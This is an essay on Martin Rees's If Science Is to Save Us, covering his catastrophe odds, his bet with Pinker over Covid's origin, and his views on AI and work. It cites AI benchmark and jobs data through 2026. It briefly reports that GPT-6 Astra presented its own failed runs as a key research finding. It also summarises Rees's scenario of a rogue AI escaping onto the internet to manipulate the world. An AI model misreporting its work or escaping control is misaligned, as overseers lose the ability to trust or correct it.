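# Martin Rees's If Science Is to Save Us (2022) on AI disruption and long-term risk

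## Rees's warnings from 2003 and how Covid-19 tested them

*If Science Is to Save Us*, by the British cosmologist Martin Rees, is about what science can do for the world and what damage it may do. Polity published it in September 2022, about two months before the chatbot ChatGPT came out. Rees names three "mega-challenges": climate and food, biotechnology, and artificial intelligence (AI). He had been writing about such dangers for some twenty years. His best-known warning, which included a numerical estimate, appeared in a 2003 book titled *Our Final Hour* in the US and *Our Final Century* in the UK. He also made a narrower prediction about biological disasters, which led to a public bet that Covid-19 nearly settled.

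Rees, born in 1942, made his name in astrophysics, where he was one of the first to propose that enormous black holes power quasars, the brilliant centres of some distant galaxies. He has spent most of his career at Cambridge, where he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He was president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010 and Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, and has sat in the House of Lords without a party since 2005. But he is not a specialist in viruses or software. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about his 2003 book, he said he wrote as "a generally concerned scientist" and quoted the experts where he could.

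Rees's number from 2003 is an estimate of catastrophic risk, though people often repeat it as an estimate of existential risk. Existential risk, the term in the Cambridge centre's name, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader. It is the chance of an event that does severe damage across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

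### What the even odds refer to

In *Our Final Hour* Rees put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last to the end of the century. *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds* (Yetman, 2026) quotes the sentence, as does *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003), a review by the former diplomat Crispin Tickell from the year the book was published. Both quotations refer to "civilisation" and not to the human species.

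Rees himself has corrected the reading that he gave humanity even odds of extinction. When the interviewer from Vision called even odds of survival "rather horrendous", he replied that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He gave a 50 per cent chance to a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. The misreading recurred fifteen years later, when the introduction to a 2018 interview, Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, said that Rees had given humanity only a marginal chance of surviving the century. Rees began his first answer by saying it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out".

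The publishers probably deserve much of the blame for the confusion. Tickell reported that the title had originally ended with a question mark, which was missing from the edition he reviewed, and that the subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. The blurb went further, and in the version on the Australian bookseller QBD's page, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, it says Rees suggests that "our species" has only a 50/50 chance. Even Rees's own article in Times Higher Education was headlined *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, though its text was about threats to "our civilisation". Popular reference works still mistakenly give the figure as a 50 per cent chance of human extinction before 2100.

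Readers can also misunderstand Rees's sentence when it is quoted accurately. An essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reproduces it correctly in a passage on existential risk, just after an estimate by another philosopher, John Leslie, that the risk of human extinction over the next five hundred years exceeds 30 per cent. The two figures cover different outcomes and different spans of time, so they are not rival estimates of the same risk.

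The estimate remains somewhat vague even after the correction. Rees has used the same 50 per cent for civilisation failing to survive and for a setback on the scale of a nuclear war. These are not obviously the same, since a civilisation might recover from such a setback within a few generations. "No better than" also makes 50 per cent the upper limit on the chance of survival, so his actual view may have been gloomier. The ambiguity had not mattered by December 2026, because nothing that had happened by then fitted either description.

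### Why he thought the odds so poor

Rees's case starts with the power that technology gives small groups. He told Vision that a tiny fraction of people have always had a bent towards mass destruction, but the damage any one of them could do used to be limited. If technology lifts that limit, the same tiny fraction becomes much more dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million would release a lethal virus given the means. The expected number of releases is close to zero when a few hundred people have the means, and rises to one when a million do.

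Biology worried Rees most because a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous, special-purpose equipment, whereas biotechnology needs only small laboratories with tools that are also used in medicine. The 2003 book gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to obtain the Ebola virus in the 1990s. Rees thought such a group might soon be able to make the virus from ingredients and instructions available on the internet. He expected regulation to have limited effect because governments would enforce it worldwide about as well as they enforce drug laws.

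Rees warned of accidents as well as malice, and coined the word "bioerror" for an accident with a pathogen that has the same effect as a bioterror attack. As Yetman recounts, the book also covers nuclear weapons, which nobody can un-invent, and a remote chance that a particle-collider experiment might set off a chain reaction that destroys the Earth. Rees thought that experiments with such a "doomsday downside" should need public approval. The book also mentions AI, alongside supercomputing and nanotechnology, but AI was far from central to the argument in 2003.

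The other half of Rees's argument is that damage spreads further in a connected society, because a breakdown in one part of a system can cause failures in the rest. He would later worry a good deal about the collapse of whole networks. In 2003 he also argued that news media can spread the psychological effects of a local disaster across an entire country. A small group can therefore do more harm at the point of attack, and that harm then spreads further. Environmental pressure from a larger and more demanding population is a separate threat, which develops more slowly and has no culprit.

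Tickell was not persuaded by the number. He had more faith in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem, and he noted that many earlier prophecies of doom had come to nothing. His smaller complaint, which Covid-19 has made more relevant, was that the book needed more about natural hazards, such as the evolution of new diseases like Aids and Sars. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, is related to the one that causes Sars.

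### How little a quiet quarter-century can tell

A rough calculation suggests that the absence of any collapse since 2003 is very weak evidence against Rees's warnings. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Rees, who never gave a yearly figure.

If the odds are exactly even for the 97 years from the end of 2003 to the end of 2100, and the risk, p, is the same every year, then the chance of getting through all 97 years is (1 − p)⁹⁷. Setting that equal to 0.5 gives a p of about 0.7 per cent. The chance of getting through the first 23 years, to the end of 2026, is then 0.993²³, or about 85 per cent. A reader who accepted Rees's odds would therefore have expected, with some confidence, no collapse by now.

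A sceptic who put the risk for the whole century at 1 per cent would have given civilisation a 99.8 per cent chance of reaching the end of 2026 intact. Rees also expected it to do so, with only slightly less confidence. Someone who gave each view a probability of one half in 2003 should now give about 46 per cent to Rees's and 54 per cent to the sceptic's. Even if civilisation reaches 2100 undamaged, the same person should still give Rees's view a probability of about one third.

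The estimate is also easier to test if the risk is constant, but Rees's reasons imply a risk that grows as the technology spreads. If the risk started near zero in 2003 and rose in a straight line, with the total for the century still at one half, the chance of a quiet first 23 years would be about 96 per cent, so those quiet years would be almost no evidence for or against the estimate.

So Rees's headline forecast is almost impossible to test within his lifetime. That doesn't make it wrong or meaningless, but his judgement needs checking against a smaller, dated forecast, and he had made one.

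### The bet with Steven Pinker

Long Bets is a website where people stake money on long-range predictions. The winnings go to charity, which keeps the scheme legal in the United States, according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Rees predicted on the site that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The terms counted people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, but excluded indirect deaths.

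No one bet against Rees's prediction for years, until the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker did so in 2017, for $400. Pinker had written two books on the long historical decline of violence, poverty, illiteracy and disease, and he thought the daily news gives people a badly skewed sample of the world. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, Rees (2021) says he "fervently hoped to lose".

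Pinker argued mainly from base rates, or how often similar events have happened before. If an extreme and specific kind of event has never occurred, he reasoned, it is unlikely to occur in any given period. There had indeed been few biological attacks. The Rajneeshee cult's poisoning made 751 people ill and killed none, and the anthrax letters in the United States killed five. An accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons programme killed 66. Rees's threshold was more than a thousand times the largest of these figures.

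Pinker also argued that "moral market forces" reward gloomy forecasters, because pessimists look serious and responsible while optimists look complacent and naive. People also tend to judge a disaster probable because it is easy to imagine, so he thought we should expect a steady supply of false alarms. His favourite example was the Y2K bug, the computer fault that some people expected to bring down civilisation at the end of 1999. This is a reason to discount forecasts of doom in general, but not a way to decide which ones to discount. Rees, who had nothing to gain but $400 for a charity, was not an obvious example of a forecaster drawn to gloom by its rewards.

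Rees answered that an average over past years is a poor guide when rare extremes cause most of the damage. He compared this to finance, where a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, so an investor who looks only at the good years will wrongly conclude that the strategy is safe. Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics follow distributions with a "thick tail", in which very large events are unlikely but not astronomically so, but he still treated the past record as the best evidence available. Rees thought the record no longer applied, because cheap gene synthesis had made far more people capable of causing such disasters. He and Pinker note that in 2018 a Canadian team reported building the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that somebody could build smallpox.

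Pinker also pointed out that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still could engineer a superbug, and that complicated plots tend to fail through mishaps and incompetence. This seems right to me about terrorists, and the record supports it. The argument is much weaker against the other half of the wager, which concerns accidents, because they require no malice and the kinds of mishap that ruin a plot can also let a virus out of a laboratory. According to the joint article, a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007.

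### Covid-19 and the settlement

Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. In *Wuhan wager* (Ridley, 2024), the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, counted at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The deaths in the second half of the year alone exceeded a million, even without counting hospital patients. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The outcome therefore depended on whether the virus had jumped to people from an animal (a zoonotic origin) or had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began.

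The bet came due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts at the time favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker said that June that they had conferred by email and immediately agreed to postpone the decision, because neither thought he could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The laboratory theory gained ground that spring, and on 27 May President Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question. Rees and Pinker warned that their bet might never be settled.

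In 2022 Rees and Pinker found a way to settle their bet. They used a question about the origin of the virus that a user named Tamay had set up on Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to precisely worded questions. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not; otherwise, Pinker would win.

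Ridley, who favours the laboratory theory and thought Rees deserved to win, predicted the outcome a few weeks before the deadline by going through the listed agencies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had taken no position, and neither had its counterparts in Europe, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong. He saw no prospect of a statement from the Chinese agency or the World Health Organization, and Public Health England no longer existed. The question resolved as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreement. Neither Pinker nor Rees appears to have announced that the $400 has reached a charity, so the payment can only be presumed.

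Rees would still have lost with a different panel of judges. Another Metaculus question, *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021), was whether most US intelligence bodies would back a laboratory leak over a natural origin by the end of 2024, and it also resolved as "No".

Pinker won the bet, although he thought the facts probably favoured Rees. Shortly before the deadline he told Ridley that he remained uncertain but would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees said that the odds had "tilted" the same way, but he hoped the truth would never come out, since an identified villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) wrote that his victory "does not resolve the scientific question". He described a conflict between two sorts of intellectual honesty, because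 a scientist should keep adjusting a belief as evidence arrives, while a bet needs a criterion and a date that both sides fixed beforehand. Their own criterion had been so vague that they had to borrow one to settle the bet.

He was right, because the Metaculus question depended on what health agencies would say in public, and they rarely put probabilities on such matters. They were likely to stay silent whether or not the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 5 per cent chance of two agencies speaking up if the leak was real, and no chance if it wasn't. Their silence should then have lowered Pinker's estimate from 60 per cent to about 59.

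The pandemic bore out only part of what Rees had warned about. He was right that a single biological event could cause millions of casualties and disrupt the whole world within months. He and Pinker agreed that the world was badly prepared for it, a point the 2022 book takes up. Whether he was right about the mechanism depends on the origin of the virus, which nobody has established. The pandemic also provides little evidence for or against his larger forecast. Civilisation survived and vaccines arrived within a year, but Covid-19 was far milder than the pathogen Rees feared most, which would be highly lethal and as contagious as a common cold.

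Official assessments of Covid-19's origin still conflict. The World Health Organization's panel of independent experts concluded, in a report that WHO (2025) announced in June 2025, that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal origin. The panel also said that China had withheld data the panel needed and that every hypothesis remains open. In February 2026, 23 of its 27 original members restated that position in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*. The US government disagrees, and the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory escape as the true origin. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a retired CIA officer was disputing the US intelligence office's claim that it could release no more of its records on the subject.

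## What the 2022 book expects of AI

In the introduction to the 2022 book, Rees calls the Covid-19 pandemic, whatever its origin, a "wake-up call" about how vulnerable people and their governments are. He opens the first chapter by saying the pandemic showed that a catastrophe in one region can spread across the world, and that international science can come to the rescue, as it did with vaccines. He hopes it will also make people take other, possibly worse, threats more seriously.

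The third of the three mega-challenges Rees lists in *If Science is to Save Us* is "enabling" AI, the "cybernet" and social media to transform the economy and society, despite their "vulnerability to malfunctions (natural or malicious) that could cascade globally". He had worried about this kind of cascading failure since 2003. It can happen without any machine having goals of its own. For example, if a software fault cut off the electricity in a large region, card payments and phone masts would fail, lorries couldn't refuel, and shops would run out of food within days.

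The word "enabling" suggests that Rees wanted the transformation to happen. In the introduction he says we should be "evangelists for new technology, not luddites", because a growing population can't get enough food and clean energy without it. His questions there about AI are fairly modest. He asks how far people should let it invade their privacy and whether they will accept a machine's decisions on things that matter to them.

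### A book mainly about scientists

One of the book's 24 numbered sections, "Computers, robots and AI", is devoted to AI. It comes fourth in the opening chapter, after sections on population and biodiversity, climate and energy, and biotechnology, and just before "Avoiding doom". The other three chapters are about what scientists are like, how they advise governments and campaign, and how countries should educate and fund them. Rees mentions that the pandemic had already lasted more than two years, so he was still writing in 2022. A paperback came out in January 2026, and Lehmanns lists it with the same four chapter titles.

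In *If Science is to Save Us*, a review of the book for the Royal Society of Biology, Kerry Smith wrote that the hook is how science can save us, but the book is really a treatise on how to do science well. She thought its long stretches on managing research wouldn't enthral general readers, though she found "endless wisdom" in it for people in senior scientific and policy jobs. Her criticism is fair given the title, but a little hard on Rees, who says in the introduction that his subject is scientists and their dealings with society. Readers who bought the book for its views on AI would have had more reason to complain.

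Other reviewers were mostly friendly. Publishers Weekly's *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022) called Rees's reasoning "sensible and down-to-earth" and welcomed the lack of gloom. The Irish Times' *If Science Is to Save Us by Martin Rees* (2022) listed the unregulated growth of AI among the ways science could end human life, along with a lab-made bioweapon. The reviewer's only criticism was that Rees, who argues that big science prizes distort funding, accepted the £1 million Templeton Prize in 2011.

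### What Rees thought AI would do to work

Rees had made his case about AI before the book, in lectures from 2014 onwards and in an essay from about 2021, often repeating whole paragraphs from one to the next. These lectures and the essay are a good guide to what he thought shortly before 2022, but not to the book's wording.

The case starts with how the machines learn. Expert players programmed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, in detail. A machine-learning system instead adjusts itself by working through a huge number of examples. Rees (2019), in *On the Future*, a lecture in the House of Lords, said that computers learn to recognise cats from millions of images, which is not how babies do it, and to translate from millions of pages of text such as European Union documents. His other favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the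 AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. It fits the argument less well, because it learned by playing against itself and needed no human games at all. (Rees also credits it with mastering chess, which was the work of a successor, AlphaZero.)

Nobody writes down the rules that such a system follows, so its decisions are hard to explain. In a 2017 lecture at Bath, *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, Rees said that even the designers don't know how their machines reach apparently insightful decisions. By 2019 he had concluded that people facing a prison term, an operation or a poor credit rating would expect to see the reasons and be able to contest them. He thought they would be entitled to feel uneasy about an algorithm even if it made better decisions on average than humans.

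There is a decent argument for that last claim, though it sounds like a preference for worse decisions. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that judges wrongly jail ten people in every thousand cases and an algorithm wrongly jails five. Judges give reasons, which appeal courts can examine. If appeals free six of the judges' ten victims, four remain in prison, compared with the five jailed by the algorithm, whose cases nobody can reopen. So the right comparison is between the errors that remain after appeals, and a comparison made "on average" may not take appeals into account.

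Rees also worried about who would hold people's data. He expected records of their movements, health and money to end up in the cloud, under a "multinational quasi-monopoly", as he put it in *The Twenty-First Century*, his essay from about 2021. Medical researchers might put the records to good use, but he thought the data was already shifting power from governments to global companies. He also foresaw convincing fake videos, strangers who could identify you in a restaurant by your face, and machines that knew enough about you to write emails in your name.

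Rees thought machines would "clearly" take over much of manufacturing and retail distribution. He wavered slightly about office work. In the Lords in February 2019, he said that machines could replace many white-collar jobs, such as routine legal work, accountancy, computer coding, medical diagnosis and even surgery. Two months later Rees (2019), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, said machines could "supplement, if not replace" them, and he kept that hedge in the later essay. The difference is smaller than it looks, because even if AI only assists accountants, a firm whose accountants each do twice the work may need only half of them.

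Plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate because they involve non-routine interaction with the physical world. Robots were still clumsy in 2017, when Rees remarked that they couldn't tie your shoelaces or cut old people's toenails. But in *Why AI could be our best soldier*, an undated magazine article, he wrote that AI can "usurp" work in call centres and Amazon warehouses.

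Rees never took a position on how AI would change the total number of jobs. In 2017 he asked whether the new machines would create as many jobs as they destroyed, as the car had done. He was more definite about poor countries. He argued that they could no longer grow by offering cheap skilled labour, as the "Asian Tiger" economies had, because robots were making it cheaper to bring factories back to rich countries. He expected this to lead to instability and more migration.

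### Could displaced workers become carers?

Rees's answer to the loss of jobs was to redistribute the wealth that automation creates. In 2017 he wanted everyone to have at least a living wage. In the 2019 lectures he considered a universal income but preferred socially useful work for everyone who could do it, above all looking after the old, the young and the sick. He said there were far too few carers and that they were badly paid, insecure and held in low esteem, though their work was more fulfilling than a job in a call centre.

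Rees could see the change happening in Scandinavia but told the Lords that there might be "ideological barriers here". In *Martin Rees* (Lambert, 2022), an interview from when the book came out, he called himself "Old Labour" and asked for higher taxes on the wealthy to pay for social services. His plan is therefore more a political proposal than a forecast, and its success depends on several things besides politics.

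Rees wants to share out the gains of global companies, but someone has to collect the money, and in the same lectures he uses tax law as a standard example of rules that nobody can enforce worldwide. A company that can move its profits abroad can avoid a tax meant to pay for carers at home. The United States, where many of the largest technology firms are based, has a better chance of taxing them than a country that only buys their services. The poor countries Rees worried about would fare worst, since they would lose the factory jobs and have almost no claim on the profits.

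The plan would also cost more than the wages of new carers, because raising the status of care means paying existing carers more. If a country with 1.5 million carers on £25,000 a year had to offer £35,000 to recruit another million, the new posts would cost £35 billion a year and the raises for existing carers another £15 billion. Even then, an accountant who used to earn £60,000 would take a large pay cut, while a former call centre worker might earn more than before. The plan suits the lowest-paid displaced workers, but many of the occupations Rees lists as threatened are well paid.

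Not everyone who moved into care work would be good at it. The work takes patience and often physical strength, and a frail person shouldn't have to put up with a carer who would rather do something else. Rees doesn't discuss suitability, which probably limits the number of potential carers more than training does.

The plan also depends on care remaining human work. Rees thinks plumbers are safe because machines can't do their work, but he thinks carers are safe because people want "real, not synthetic, empathy". That preference can persist even when machines are competent, just as people still pay to hear live musicians. It looks less secure when the person receiving care isn't the one paying, and a government short of money can buy a machine for a tenth of the price.

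### Machines "going rogue"

Until at least 2017, Rees also discussed a stranger danger, which researchers now call an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power over people. In a late 2014 lecture published by the New Statesman, he asked whether robots would stay docile or start "going rogue". He imagined a "hyper-computer" with a mind of its own that got into the internet and used it to manipulate the rest of the world. Its goals might have nothing to do with human wishes, and it might treat people as an encumbrance. Rees also cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need to make, because it could design even better machines itself.

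Rees (2015) repeated the scenario in almost the same words in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, written for a collection on the website Edge. He said that experts disagreed about how fast machines were advancing but hardly at all about the direction, and that the cautious ones thought in terms of centuries. He raised the rogue machine again in the 2017 Bath lecture, this time adding that some people found such worries premature and were more concerned about "real stupidity" than artificial intelligence.

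In both 2019 lectures and the later essay, Rees discussed AI without mentioning the rogue machine. He gave much of the space to the unexplained prison sentence and the cloud quasi-monopoly, neither of which had been in the Bath lecture. He still said it was unclear whether robots would be "idiot savants" or superhuman, so he hadn't ruled the danger out. He gave no reason for dropping the rogue machine and may simply have tired of it, but the omission fits with a third mega-challenge that is about malfunctions.

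The book's reviewers still mentioned rogue AI in 2022. Smith's list of looming crises includes "artificial intelligence gone rogue". The Financial Times reviewer Clive Cookson, quoted on the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's page for the book, described the mega-challenges as running from climate catastrophe to "AI taking over the world". Neither phrase closely resembles Rees's own summary of the third challenge.

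### Post-human heirs

Rees was much more relaxed about powerful machines in space. He told the American Philosophical Society that robots would dominate soonest there, and that this "should worry us less". He calls whatever comes after us "post-human", a term that covers both modified organisms and electronic minds.

Rees argues that humans are unlikely to be the end point of evolution, because the Sun is about 4.5 billion years old and has some six billion years left. Brains made of living cells must have chemical and metabolic limits, which we may already be close to, and electronic computers have fewer. Human-level AI might take decades or centuries, but the difference is trivial over billions of years. Rees concludes that machines will eventually do nearly all the thinking.

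Rees expects this to happen away from Earth for two reasons. First, electronic minds need no air and may prefer zero gravity, where robots can also build enormous structures. Second, by 2100 a few adventurers may be living on Mars, badly adapted to it and beyond the reach of regulators. They would have strong reasons to redesign themselves with genetic and cyborg technology, and could become a new species within a few centuries. Rees would restrict such techniques on Earth but wish the pioneers luck. He firmly rejects mass emigration, since dealing with climate change is "a doddle" compared with making Mars habitable.

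These reasons suggest that post-humans might do well in space, but not that electronic minds would first appear there. Companies build their computers on Earth, and the hyper-computer in Rees's own 2014 scenario was also built there. The Martian route also requires the settlers to turn themselves into "fully inorganic intelligences", a step he introduces with an "if" and doesn't argue for.

Rees thinks of these beings partly as heirs. In the magazine article he says our intelligence could begin billions of years of evolution "even more marvellous" than the evolution that produced us. He adds that a biological, environmental or cyber catastrophe this century could prevent it. This is existential risk in its second sense, the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. But he has "zero confidence" that the dominant minds a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us.

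Whether intelligent machines would be an inheritance worth protecting depends mostly on whether they would be conscious, and Rees's view on this shifted slightly. In 2015 he said we would have no more reason to disparage capable robots as zombies than to think that of other people. In 2017 he reported, without taking sides, that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is special to organic brains. If it is, a galaxy full of brilliant machines would contain nobody to enjoy it, and human extinction would be as bad as if the machines had never existed.

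Rees gives this vision a paragraph in the introduction to the 2022 book. He writes that the creatures that watch the Sun die will be more different from us than we are from a bug. He then says that the book has a narrower theme, the Earth and mainly the present century.

### Rules that nobody can enforce everywhere

Rees's main remedy for this century is international. He says in the introduction that no nation can regulate dangerous innovations by itself, especially those led by global companies. A "key issue" is therefore how much sovereignty countries should give up to new bodies similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, or the World Health Organization. He had asked the same question about the same two bodies in the 2014 lecture, so the idea was not a response to Covid-19.

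In his lectures he doubted that it would work. He repeated his old comparison with drug laws and warned that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere". In a newspaper interview, *Martin Rees Q&A* (Tucker, 2019), he said that the atomic energy agency can check whether countries comply, but that regulations on cyber technology and biotechnology will be harder to enforce. The reason is the one he gave in 2003, that biotechnology, unlike bomb-making, is inconspicuous.

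The nuclear agency that Rees holds up as a model works because inspectors can find large facilities such as uranium plants. He thinks the newer dangers don't depend on such facilities, which makes the model hard to apply to them. AI falls between the two cases. Training the most powerful systems takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could find about as easily as a uranium plant. But a finished system is only a file, and once someone has copied it, inspectors have little to examine. An agency on the nuclear model might therefore control who builds the strongest AI, but not who uses it afterwards.

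Rees's other hope is public pressure. Politicians have little incentive to deal with global dangers that may not arrive while they are in office, so he thinks they will act only if there is "a clamour from voters". He thinks scientists should help create one through campaign groups, journalism and charismatic allies, and The Irish Times names David Attenborough and Greta Thunberg as examples. Unlike Attenborough and Thunberg, who can point to floods and dying reefs, a campaigner against a global network collapse can only warn of it, and warnings were not enough before Covid-19. Rees noted in the essay from about 2021 that the related viruses behind SARS and MERS had both emerged within the previous twenty years, yet even rich countries were still unprepared.

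## AI's abilities and jobs since ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most of Rees's examples before 2022 were programs that did one thing, such as playing Go or recognising cats. The new models could write code, draft letters and answer customers' questions, tasks done by many of the workers he had expected machines to replace. Rees found the models exciting but doubted they would keep improving so fast.

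### Has the surge levelled off?

In November 2024 Digital Science, a company that makes software for researchers, released a short video in which Rees talked about AI. Kundu reports in *TL;DR Shorts* that Rees thought the hype was exaggerated and argued that technologies surge and then level off. Only 12 years passed between Sputnik, the first satellite, and the first Moon landing, but spaceflight has made very little progress since. It took 50 years to get from the first transatlantic flight to the jumbo jet, and commercial flying has barely changed since then. Rees warned against assuming that AI's surge would continue.

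AI has continued to improve. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The model was also considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30 per cent faster.

Models are also getting better at routine computer use, such as filling in forms and updating customer records. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested its GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a standard test of such work. Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took an estimated 40 minutes per task, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

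The gains vary by subject. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Astra scored 166 on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Results on real office work are less impressive. Epoch also gives models the tasks its own staff do and marks the results by the same standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round the two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of answers so tightly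 that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard either, including the two at the top of its index. Work that falls short of the standard can still be useful, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes, which limits its economic effect. The effect is larger when a model meets the standard, as had already happened with one simple chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates.

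The unevenness is probably partly because a computer can mark code instantly, so developers can train a model on millions of marked attempts, whereas nobody can mark research plans that way. Models keep reaching the top of new benchmarks, but benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason why AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its scores. Their claim differs from Rees's because they expect models to pass the human standard on more and more tasks.

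The comparison with aircraft works best for what ordinary customers notice. Airliners stopped getting faster largely because few passengers would pay for more speed. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time, and airlines retired it in 2003. Something similar may be happening with AI. Mowshowitz says Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, for most purposes, though he recommends Fable for hard, long or complex tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Fable is already not worth its price for many tasks. So someone who uses AI to write emails could see a plateau while physicists still see improvement.

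The comparison with Apollo fails to explain why progress stops, because Apollo had a fixed goal. *The Future of Spaceflight*, an article by Rees for the Science Museum, describes the mission's primary objective as completing a national goal set by President Kennedy in 1961. Once the astronauts were home, the government had much less reason to keep paying. AI companies have no such goal and can sell each improvement.

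Rees's examples also can't be used to predict when a surge will end. Sputnik and the Moon landing were 12 years apart, and the same interval from ChatGPT's release would end in 2034, while 50 years would end in 2072. Anyone who took his warning in 2024 as a reason to expect slower progress soon was wrong, though the warning was sensible as a general rule and it is still unknown whether progress will eventually plateau.

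### Call centres

Rees thought AI could take over call centre work, and the industry has begun to shrink. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts the number of workers worldwide 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall, and the latest fall was the steepest.

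There is some reason to blame AI. In middle-income countries, call centre employment kept pace with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office work would not produce that pattern, though the timing alone doesn't show whether chatbots or other changes in customer service were responsible. Call centre operators are open about their plans to use AI. The chief executive of TaskUs, for example, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent.

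In the Philippines, though, contact centres and related business services are still hiring. They added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4 per cent, and now employ 1.68 million, according to industry figures in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. The industry association has cut its best-case 2028 target for the wider outsourcing sector from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan sees this as partly a correction of ambitious expectations, and he warns that American proposals to discourage offshoring could also hold back hiring.

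Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine numbers are for 2025 and cover more than call centres, and some of the work may be moving abroad. The United States had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and now has 2,753,000, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, found that overseas call centres were still growing fast. A company that automates its simple calls and sends the difficult ones to Manila cuts jobs at home and adds a smaller number abroad.

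Companies can also reduce their workforce without sacking anyone. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which support workers with AI assistance resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. At that rate, a company needs 13 per cent fewer workers to resolve the same number of problems. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual staff turnover in American contact centres at 30 to 45 per cent, so a company that stopped replacing leavers could make that reduction in five months or less.

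Rees was therefore right about the direction, but a fall of about one job in nineteen is far less than a takeover. He also feared that poor countries could no longer grow by offering cheap skilled labour. He was thinking of factories, and it is still unclear whether the same is true of services, since call centres have stalled or declined across middle-income countries as a group but not in the Philippines.

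### Coding and other office work

The most detailed evidence on office work comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, through to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could do their tasks, and tracked employment in each group by age.

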